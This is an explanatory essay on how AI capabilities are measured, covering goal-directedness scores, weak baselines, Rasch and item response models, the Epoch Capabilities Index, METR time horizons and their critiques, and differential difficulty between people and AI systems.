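Claude Fable 5 had the best final results, but GPT-5.6 Sol improved more per dollar. In the harder of two chess conditions, Claude Fable 5 rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% at the last five checkpoints, and GPT-5.6 Sol rose from nearly 0% to 36.9%. Across chess, Go and Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an estimated 298 percentage points per $1,000, compared with 57 for Claude Fable 5. The rate can exceed 100 because most of the gain cost far less than $1,000.

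These rates depend on price as well as learning, so if a provider halved its prices, its agent's plasticity would double. Each chess score came from twelve games, so a single extra win adds more than 8 points, although fitting a curve through all the checkpoints reduces this noise. Efficiency also varied by game. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest plasticity on the board games, but its average score in the adventure game NetHack fell from about 570 to 420. Singh and colleagues therefore recommend measuring plasticity across a range of tasks instead of treating it as a fixed trait of a model.

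### What a system's skills predict

A solver can have every skill a task requires and still do badly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure this shortfall. By *goal-directedness* they mean how far a system uses its capabilities to pursue the goal it has been given:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (predicted result − random result)

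The predicted result is what the system would achieve if it made full use of its measured skills. A score of 1 means it did, and 0 means it performed no better than chance.

Their tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. In the simplest task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but the readings were typically off by about 10%. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers gave it a separate task in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower, choosing the blocks as a solver with those measurement errors would.

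Suppose that two random blocks have an average combined height of 15 cm, the simulations predict that the model's towers will average 17 cm, and they actually average 16.5 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17 − 15) = 0.75. Another model that measures less accurately might have a predicted height of 16 cm and reach it. It would score 1, despite building shorter towers.

In a second task, the models knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. In a third, they also had to build the towers while a fifth of their actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them. The last task kept all of this but made the heights unknown. For each task, the researchers predicted the result from separate tests of skills such as listing possible arrangements, choosing the best, and building a specified pair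 of towers.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably take several measurements, but it took only one per block and built a poor pair of towers.

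The models ranked in roughly the same order by goal-directedness on all four tasks, and this order differed from their ranking by performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building specified towers in isolation, but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build, so their goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored close to 1 for goal-directedness on that task, although they didn't do it perfectly. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results on the two-block tower, but not enough to close the gap.

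Low effort is only one possible explanation for the gap. Another is length, since language models often do worse in long conversations. To test this, the researchers took the Gemini models through all the subtasks in one continuous conversation. The models generally still did better than on the full task, so length doesn't explain the whole gap.

Combining skills may also be a skill. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures by AI agents, finds that agents often fail a whole task even when they carry out most of its steps correctly. Compounding errors explain some of this, since ten independent steps that each succeed 95% of the time will all succeed only about 60% of the time. Everitt and colleagues' simulations account for this compounding. But agents may also be bad at noticing and undoing an early mistake, which tests of single skills wouldn't reveal. The researchers found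 that the models nearly always had the right general approach, so poor planning is a less likely cause in these small tasks. Their results don't cover reasoning models, which frequently invented the environment's replies.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that behaviour alone can't distinguish a lack of goal-directedness from a lack of ability. They had the model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grids and decoded a rough map of the grid from its internal activity. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so a move that is wrong on the real grid could be sensible on the model's inaccurate map. Distraction also contributed to the errors. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, 75% of the model's wrong moves went towards the key.

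Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*, compared fifteen current models' scores on simulated banking tasks with the scores predicted from their results on ordinary benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8 against a prediction of 68.5, and Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7 against 62.7. The ranking of these gaps stayed fairly stable across separate groups of tasks, so they are probably not just noise, though all the tasks came from banking. But the predictions were off by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5.9 for guessing the average of the other models. A gap could also reflect special training in using software tools as well as effort, because it includes everything the benchmarks failed to predict. The predictions were based on the results of models by other developers, so a model's "own" baseline would shift if the researchers changed which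 models they included.

### When the baseline is too low

Self-relative scores can help us decide whether to keep a training method, or whether a disappointing agent needs new skills or better use of the ones it has. They don't show which agent would do a job best. Any error in the baseline also becomes an error in the score. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly before extra training and 66% afterwards. If badly written instructions lower the first result to 48%, the apparent gain rises from 6 percentage points to 18.

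This happens often in AI research. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt to replicate seven papers that claimed better reasoning after reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good answers. The improvements didn't replicate because the papers had reported baselines well below the models' previously published scores. The same work cites a review of 76 papers that claimed to solve certain equations faster with machine learning than with standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the baseline for the standard methods was too weak.

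*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that several widely cited gains shrank substantially or disappeared when models had the same computing budget, instructions and test version before and after training. Some training also teaches a model to guess where it previously declined to answer, which can raise its score without any new knowledge. Test questions in the original training data can also inflate the score. Some studies had reported gains even from random or incorrect rewards, but when Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, only accurate rewards produced steady improvement.

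Bad luck on the first test can be enough to lower a person's baseline. If the average score is 50 and the test's reliability is 0.9, pupils who score 30 should average about 32 on a second test without learning anything. With a reliability of 0.5, they should average about 40. A remedial class that selects the lowest scorers will therefore seem to work even if it teaches nothing.

In Chollet's formula, overlooking what a system already knew inflates its score in two ways. If we missed the 200 bits that the first card player started with, its priors would fall from 0.2 to 0 and its generalization difficulty would rise from 0.5 to as much as 0.7. Its score would then rise from 0.5 to as much as 0.7 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.88.

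Goal-directedness has a related weakness. A model that takes too few measurements in both the main task and the separate test will have a low predicted result, so it can still score 1. Everitt and colleagues assume that models use their skills more fully on short tasks than on long ones, and their results mostly support this. A score clearly above 1 would at least show that the researchers had underestimated the model's skills. A gain of 18 points doesn't show whether there was such an underestimate, and the only way to check is to run the first test again under the same conditions as the second.

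## How can solvers and tasks be placed on one scale?

An AI system that answers 66% of questions correctly might be a strong system on a hard test or a weak one on an easy test, so you can't compare two systems by their percentages if they took different tests. School examiners have the same problem when students sit different papers. One solution is an *item response model*, a statistical model that places solvers' abilities and tasks' difficulties on one scale, using only a record of which solvers succeeded at which tasks.

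### The Rasch model

The simplest item response model, named after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, gives each solver one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty. The chance of success depends only on the difference between the two:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula traces an S-shaped *logistic curve*:

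| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of success | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 1 to 9 |
| −1.1 | 25% | 1 to 3 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 9 to 1 |

The percentages rise quickly in the middle and slowly at the ends, but every extra 1.1 points of ability triples the odds.

Suppose a pupil called Leo answers half the questions in a hard set and three quarters of those in an easy set. The hard set's difficulty then equals Leo's ability, and the easy set's is 1.1 lower. Maya takes only the hard set and gets 75%, which puts her 1.1 above Leo. Ines takes only the easy set and gets 50%, which puts her 1.1 below him. Maya and Ines have answered none of the same questions, but we can place them 2.2 apart. The model also predicts that Maya would get 90% on the easy set and Ines 25% on the hard one. If Maya took the easy set and got only 60%, we would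 have to conclude that one number isn't enough to describe her. With real data, a computer adjusts all the abilities and difficulties together until the predictions match the results as closely as possible.

This makes a question's difficulty depend less on the people who happened to answer it. A class of stronger pupils would get more of both sets right, but if the model holds, the sets would still be 1.1 apart. Unlike Hochberg's complexity and expected ability, the Rasch model's difficulty and ability both come from one table of results. Its *difficulty* is therefore relative to the solvers in that table and doesn't measure how much information a task requires.

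*Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018), which applies item response models to AI systems, points out that ability and difficulty must share a scale because the models subtract one from the other. A system with an ability of 4 has an even chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 4.

But it would also have an even chance if both numbers were 104. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the differences unchanged, so it changes no prediction, and we couldn't tell from any set of results which version is correct. Someone has to choose the zero point. If we put Leo at 1.1, Maya is at 2.2 and looks twice as able. If we put him at 101.1, she is at 102.2 and looks about 1% more able. So "twice as able" has no meaning on this scale, just as "twice as hot" has none in Celsius. Maya's odds of success on any question are still three times Leo's, because that ratio depends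 only on the gap between their abilities.

More complex item response models also give each task a *slope*, which describes how sharply the task separates stronger solvers from weaker ones. The size of the unit is then arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. Such a scale needs two fixed points, as Celsius has the freezing and boiling points of water.

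### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fixes the scale of its Epoch Capabilities Index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the index combines nearly 40 benchmarks so that systems can still be compared after individual benchmarks become too easy. An old system and a new one may have no benchmark in common, but systems released between them connect the two, as Leo connected Maya and Ines.

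Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the calculation. It treats a system's score on a whole benchmark much as the Rasch model treats a pupil's chance on a question, and it gives each benchmark its own slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

ARC-AGI, a version of Chollet's grid puzzles, and WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A system with an ECI of 140 should score 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML, while a system at 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. The steeper slope makes ARC-AGI better at separating systems near 145, but ARC-AGI also stops being useful sooner, because it takes only about 13 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on it, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

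Scores close to 0% or 100% provide little information about a system's ability, so Epoch AI includes a system only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. Scores near the extremes also make a benchmark's difficulty hard to estimate. If every system scores close to zero on a new benchmark, it is difficult to tell whether the benchmark is hard or impossibly hard. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, says it probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason.

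In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, the highest at the time. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a score of about 126. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, a little less than the gap between the two fixed points. A score is meaningful only in comparison with others on the scale. If Epoch AI had fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0 and GPT-5 at 100, Astra would have scored 185 and GPT-4 would have had a negative score, though their abilities would be the same.

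Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes the same point about absolute values, and adds that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Under the formula, a 10-point gain multiplies a system's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor wherever the system starts, about 8 on ARC-AGI and about 2 on WeirdML. The factor is constant because the formula assumes a logistic curve. Epoch AI notes that other things we care about may not rise in step with the index.

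The scores also depend on the comparison group. Epoch AI fits all systems and benchmarks jointly, so new results for other systems can slightly shift a system's score. It publishes a range of plausible values for each score except the two fixed points, which it set by hand. A specialised system may score low overall even if it is the best in its field.

### Difficulty in hours

You can't tell from an ECI of 150 whether a system could do any particular task. METR, a non-profit research organisation, tried to solve this by measuring difficulty in working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time at tasks that take skilled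 people two hours. The system's own working time, which is usually much shorter, isn't part of the calculation.

METR's current collection has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes people about three seconds. Writing a Python script to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades takes about eight hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt them with the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. It discards failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the remaining times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as a two-hour task, because two is twice one and half of four.

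Seven research tasks in the original collection work differently. People had a fixed eight hours for each task, and an AI system succeeds if it matches the average score of the people who spent about that long.

Each AI system then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ task length)))

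This has the same form as the Rasch model, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability and the logarithm of the task's length in place of difficulty. The main difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long humans take rather than estimating it from the AI systems' results, so adding another system doesn't change the horizons of the others.

Suppose a system has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6 for each doubling of task length. Its chance of success is 50% on a five-hour task, 35% on a ten-hour task and 65% on a two-and-a-half-hour task. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Reaching those odds takes 1.39 ÷ 0.6 = 2.3 halvings of the task's length, so the 80% horizon is about one hour, or about a fifth of the 50% horizon. This is typical of the systems that Kwa and colleagues tested, whose 80% horizons were four to six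 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

METR fits a separate slope for each system, so the ranking of systems by horizon can depend on the success rate chosen. For example, a system with a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.4 has an 80% horizon of 22 minutes, while one with a 50% horizon of three hours and a slope of 0.8 has an 80% horizon of 54 minutes. The Rasch model keeps the ranking the same at every success rate by giving every solver the same slope. In tests of alternative methods in March 2026, METR (2026) found that a shared slope also predicted success on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did.

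A system with a 50% chance of success on a group of tasks may still succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The time a task takes people leaves out much of what makes it hard for a particular system.

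One reanalysis, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that ignoring this variation makes METR's 80% horizons about ten times too long. When METR tried other curves, they mostly lengthened the 80% horizons, by up to a factor of two. A tenfold error seems unlikely because METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks of the same length together, so the results already reflect much of the variation. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat an 80% horizon as a guarantee of reliability.

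### The latest horizons

In January 2026, METR (2026) published estimates based on its enlarged set of tasks. The 50% horizon was 214 minutes for GPT-5 (95% confidence interval 117 to 480) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (170 to 729). In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent systems' horizons by as much as a quarter, and estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 11 hours and 59 minutes. On 8 May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that the tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives METR's estimate for that system as at least 16 hours.

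When Epoch AI launched its index, it noted that 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that still holds, Astra's 17-point lead over GPT-5 would give it a horizon about ten times as long, or roughly 35 hours. METR couldn't check this with its current tasks, none of which takes people more than 30 hours.

Near the top of the range, the result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. The 50% horizon fell because removing failures on very easy tasks makes the curve steeper, which moves the 50% point toward shorter tasks. We should therefore be cautious about small differences between leading systems.

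The human times for long tasks are also uncertain. METR's collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them, and the other 26 rely on estimates.

### Whose hours?

Kwa and colleagues ran a small test of how much the human times depend on who does the work. They compared how long maintainers and outside contractors needed to fix real issues from one of METR's software projects. One issue took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before the maintainers could use it. On the four issues with times for both groups, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

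If those ratios applied to every task, switching from contractors' times to maintainers' times would shorten a 4-hour horizon to 48 minutes at a ratio of 5, or to about 13 minutes at a ratio of 18. The AI system would still succeed at the same tasks. Dividing every task's length by the same number subtracts a constant from every difficulty and from every system's ability, so it only moves the zero point. The order of the systems and the doubling time of their horizons would stay the same.

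The ratios come from only four issues, which depended on knowing the project, and METR tries to write tasks that don't require such knowledge. The AI systems' results on these issues were roughly what the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. In one case, maintainers could add simple comments to ten files in less than five minutes, but the AI systems never fully succeeded in 30 attempts. METR concludes that a two-hour task is best understood as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer who doesn't know the project. That is a reasonable reading, but it means that a two-hour task is quite different from two hours of an experienced employee's work.

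### Criticism of the human timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's data on human completion times are too poor to support any meaningful conclusion. METR recruited mostly through its employees' professional contacts and used about three successful attempts per task. It paid people by the hour, so working slowly could earn them more. It also offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest person on each task got the speed bonus. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Witkin concludes that the human times are inflated, which also inflates the AI systems' time horizons.

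METR did not comment before the article appeared, but it has discussed many of the same problems elsewhere. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa agreed that many people overstate the precision of the horizons and that top engineers would be faster than METR's contractors. He said he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He didn't discuss the hourly pay.

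METR does describe a bias in the other direction. Suppose two people finish a task in two and three hours, and a third gives up after six. METR records the geometric mean of the two successes, about 2.4 hours. Counting the failure as at least six hours would raise the mean to at least 3.3. METR leaves failures out because people often gave up for reasons that don't apply to an AI system, such as boredom or the chance to earn more on another task. This makes tasks look shorter, which works against the inflation that Witkin describes, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

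These failures make it hard to compare the AI systems with the contractors themselves. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the contractors, they got a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half, although METR would pay contractors for up to eight hours on a task. METR regards this horizon as artificially low. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, a forum post, defines the horizon as the task length at which human and AI success rates cross, but the result is fragile because it depends on how well people do on long tasks. If properly motivated people did about twice as well on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would fall from 444 billion minutes to 35.9 minutes.

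Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. METR accepts this. According to its March analysis, 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. With so much noise, the longest task lengths are likely to be overestimates, because of regression to the mean. METR's rough correction would cut the leading systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

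METR's main defence is that the growth of the horizons matters more than their exact values. Its tasks differ in length by a factor of about 10,000, so random errors by a factor of two or three barely affect the trend. Witkin replies that the errors may not be random. If experts would save much more time on long tasks than on short ones, the two differ less in length than METR's times imply, and progress has been slower than it appears.

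This is possible, but the little available evidence points the other way. METR timed contractors on six tasks from a benchmark whose creators had estimated how long an engineer familiar with the code would need. The four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took the contractors about 33 minutes on average, while the two estimated at one to four hours took a little over two hours, in line with the estimate. So the contractors' disadvantage was largest on the short tasks. Using times for people who know the code would lower the weaker systems' horizons the most and make growth look faster, and Kwa and colleagues did find shorter doubling times on that benchmark. Six tasks are too few to settle the question, and Kwa concedes in the note that systematic errors in the estimates for long tasks could have distorted the apparent acceleration in 2025.

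In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in AI systems' average success rates. Human times could hardly have predicted success rates so well if they were little more than noise, so Witkin's claim that no meaningful conclusion is possible goes too far.

### Equal steps in time

Time has a true zero, but doubling the horizon may not always take the same increase in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether it does, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They used a version of the Rasch model to estimate how difficult each task was for the AI systems, and allowed the relationship between that difficulty and the time humans take to be nonlinear where the data required it.

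Overall, tasks that took people longer were harder for the AI systems, but the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical 30-minute task was only slightly harder than a typical 2-minute one. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curve also predicted success on unseen tasks better than the straight line that METR assumes, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

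Nguyen and Fithian then plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into time. Once shifted and rescaled, these abilities nearly matched METR's published horizons on its logarithmic chart, and were closer to them than the pair's own corrected horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of ability on these tasks than of how long a task a system can complete. The match depends on the time tasks take humans and their difficulty for AI rising together over most of the range, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this will continue for tasks longer than those METR already has.

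## Are the same goals hard for people and for AI systems?

METR bases a task's difficulty on how long people take, and exam designers base a question's difficulty on how many people fail it. We can measure an AI system on a scale like this only if tasks that are harder for people are generally harder for the system too. METR's data fit this pattern reasonably well over most of the difficulty range, but the pattern isn't guaranteed to hold.

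Suppose a quiz has 50 picture puzzles and 50 questions about obscure historical dates. The average adult gets 75% of the puzzles and 25% of the dates right, so the designers rate the puzzles as easy and the dates as hard. An AI system gets 25% of the puzzles and 75% of the dates right. Both score 50% overall, but the system does better on the questions rated hard. If we fitted a curve like METR's to the system's results, its success rate would rise with difficulty, and we would predict that it does best on the hardest questions anyone could write. The system's total score is correct, but an ability level based on the human ratings would be meaningless.

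### Differential item functioning

*Differential item functioning*, or DIF, occurs when equally able solvers from two groups have different chances of answering a particular question correctly. A gap between the groups doesn't by itself show DIF, because pupils at one school may be more able and so do better on every question. In the quiz, the adult and the system have the same total, so we can compare them directly. On the Rasch scale, a 25% chance is 1.1 points below even odds and a 75% chance is 1.1 points above. The dates are therefore 2.2 points easier for the system than for an equally able adult, and the puzzles are 2.2 points harder.

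With real data, researchers can estimate each question's difficulty separately for each group, put both sets of estimates on a common scale, and look for questions whose difficulty still differs. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses this procedure to compare men with other students. Using a common scale removes any overall gap between the groups. Differential item functioning (DIF) therefore only shows which questions are unusually hard for a group compared with the rest of the test, so a test can't have DIF against AI systems on every question.

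A question with DIF can still be a good question. Maeda and Lu (2025), in *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, analysed 42,180 questions from school tests in English and mathematics. Many of the words they linked to DIF came from minor topics that the tests were supposed to cover. If one group has studied more geometry, the geometry questions will show DIF even if they measure geometry well. The date questions in our quiz also measure knowledge of dates, but it is a mistake to put them on the same difficulty scale as the puzzles.

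Translating a question can change its difficulty for AI models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares models' results on English questions with their results on translations. On average, 48% of the questions in a set of school mathematics problems differed significantly in difficulty from the English versions, after a correction for the overall gap between the languages. The average was 32% for MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, though its Swahili version reached 69%. Across both benchmarks, the average shift in difficulty changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Translation doesn't change the arithmetic in a problem, so something else must also affect how hard it is for a model.

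A rougher way to compare people with AI models is to look at which questions each finds hard.

### Mistakes on easy questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models on addition, anagrams, geography, science and text editing. They rated the difficulty of most questions by a simple feature, such as the number of letters in an anagram, and used a survey to convert these ratings into the percentage of people expected to fail. This was 18% for the anagram "efe" (fee), 50% for "ngiotuq" (quoting) and 97% for "elmtweoascnednkg" (acknowledgements).

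The models generally made more mistakes on questions that people rated as harder, but they also made mistakes on the easiest ones. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got as many as 60% of the easiest questions right. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, although it was almost perfect on the easier science questions. Models that could add 50-digit numbers might still fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Someone who checked only the answers to hard questions would therefore have missed many errors.

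These models date from 2020 to 2023, and the study excluded systems that use tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected dozens of similar failures by newer models, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. However, they called these examples anecdotal, and those models are now old too. Nobody seems to have repeated the full study on current systems.

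A later study of exam questions, *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), compared 21 models, from Llama 2 to GPT-5, with real students on 4,183 questions from four tests. Among the third of questions that were easiest for students, the share that most models got wrong was zero on the medical licensing exam and at most 1.3% on each of the other tests. Widely shared failures on easy exam questions had therefore almost disappeared, but individual models could still make scattered mistakes. GPT-5 got between 2% and 8% of the questions wrong on each test, and some of those may have been easy for students.

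### Comparing difficulty question by question

Li and colleagues also used the Rasch model to estimate how hard each question was for the 21 AI models, treating them as a class of students. They then compared the models' order of difficulty with the human students' order using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.39 for mathematics questions from the SAT (the American college admission test), about 0.3 for two tests of reading and language, and 0.13 for the medical exam.

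These correlations are weak partly because the questions were too easy for the models. For about 76% of the medical questions, at least 19 of the 21 models answered correctly. The order of difficulty among those questions depends on whether zero, one or two models made a mistake, so it contains very little information. The SAT questions had only three levels of human difficulty, which limits how precisely the human and model orders can be compared.

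A more informative measure is how often nearly all the models solved the questions that students found hardest. In the medical exam, 70% of the hardest third of questions were each solved by at least 19 models, compared with about 78% of the rest (calculated from the overall figure of 76%). Difficulty for students therefore made very little difference. In SAT mathematics, the share was 32% for the hardest third and, by the same calculation, about 66% for the rest, so difficulty for students made a large difference.

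One plausible explanation is that people and models differ more in what they know than in how they are affected by long chains of reasoning. Few medical students have studied a particular rare disease, but a model's training text may describe it hundreds of times. A long mathematics problem gives both students and models more chances to make a mistake. Four exams aren't enough to establish this explanation, especially since the medical questions were so easy for the models.

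According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026), models can preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests. They are worse at matching the absolute level of difficulty. On a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated how hard the questions were.

Language models don't reliably predict which questions people will find difficult. When Li and colleagues tested this, GPT-5's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the students' results, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. The models' predictions tended to agree more with one another than with the students' results. Instructing the models to answer like a weak student usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026)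 also found that GPT 5.4 tended to rate reading and writing questions as too easy. More capable models may therefore be worse judges of what people find hard, which would be a problem if researchers used them to build difficulty scales.

### A mismatch that closed: ARC-AGI-2

In March 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people averaged 60% on the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original ARC, while OpenAI's o1-pro scored 1%. If we treat these averages as the chances of solving a typical puzzle, the gap is about 5 points on the Rasch scale, more than twice the gap in our quiz. General weakness probably doesn't explain the gap, because o1-pro could already answer many university-level questions that most people would fail.

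In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 95%. On the same rough calculation, this put Astra 2.5 points ahead of the average person, reversing a 5-point gap in 18 months. The puzzles were therefore not permanently beyond AI systems. Some of the original mismatch also came from the selection, because the designers had chosen puzzles that people could solve and that were hard for AI systems at the time. Puzzles chosen this way are good evidence of the weaknesses of those systems, but poor evidence of permanent differences between people and machines.

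The mismatch in average scores was temporary, but the new score doesn't mean that the same puzzles are now hard for people and AI systems. Scores so close to 0% and 100% give little information about which puzzles are harder for a system. To compare the order of difficulty for people and AI systems, researchers would need results for each puzzle from systems that solve roughly half of them.

### Eighteen scales instead of one

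A system can be better than most people at one kind of task and worse at another. *recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites systems that handle advanced mathematics but struggle with long games such as Pokémon. Its author worked on ADeLe, a method that replaces a single difficulty scale with 18 separate ones. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and reports its results for 15 language models.

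Eleven scales cover capabilities such as attention, logical reasoning and understanding other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The remaining two measure how long a task takes and how unusual it is. These two are separate from the others because a question with ten simple sums is harder to get completely right than a question with one, even though it doesn't require better arithmetic. Similarly, a model may answer a famous puzzle from memory without being able to solve an unfamiliar one.

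Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, and the levels loosely reflect how few people would answer correctly. In a well-known psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. A question about where Sally will look for it might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

The researchers applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, which required almost 290,000 ratings. GPT-4o rated the questions using a written description and three sample questions for each level. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each one, and settled large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the human ratings averaged 0.86 on a standard index where anything above 0.7 is considered good. This is reassuring after the evidence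 that models underestimate how hard questions are for people, but the researchers didn't compare GPT-4o's ratings with how well people answered the questions.

To measure a system's knowledge of natural science, the method uses only questions whose demand for natural science is at least as high as any other demand. It then fits a logistic curve to the system's results and takes the 50% point as the system's ability, much as METR does for time horizons. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that Llama 3.1 405B had an average score of 62% on about 3,800 such questions and an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest questions would lower its average below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3. Adding other AI systems to the comparison wouldn't change its ability either, whereas it can change a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

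These profiles help explain why a system can do well on one "reasoning" benchmark and badly on another. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5% on GSM8K, where a typical question requires level 2 quantitative and level 1 logical reasoning, but only 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, where the demands are around 4 or 5. It scored slightly lower on the science benchmark GPQA (59.1%) than on the easier version of OlymMATH (61.8%). GPQA requires less reasoning but more scientific knowledge.

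The researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each system to estimate whether that system would answer a new question correctly. Each predictor used the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. One way to test a predictor is to give it a question that the system answered correctly and one that it answered incorrectly, then check whether it assigns the first a higher chance of success. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. ADeLe's predictors were right about 84% of the time on familiar kinds of task, 81% on new tasks and 75% on entirely new benchmarks. A language model trained to make predictions from the text of the questions did equally well on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones, at 79%, but the gap was much larger on new benchmarks.

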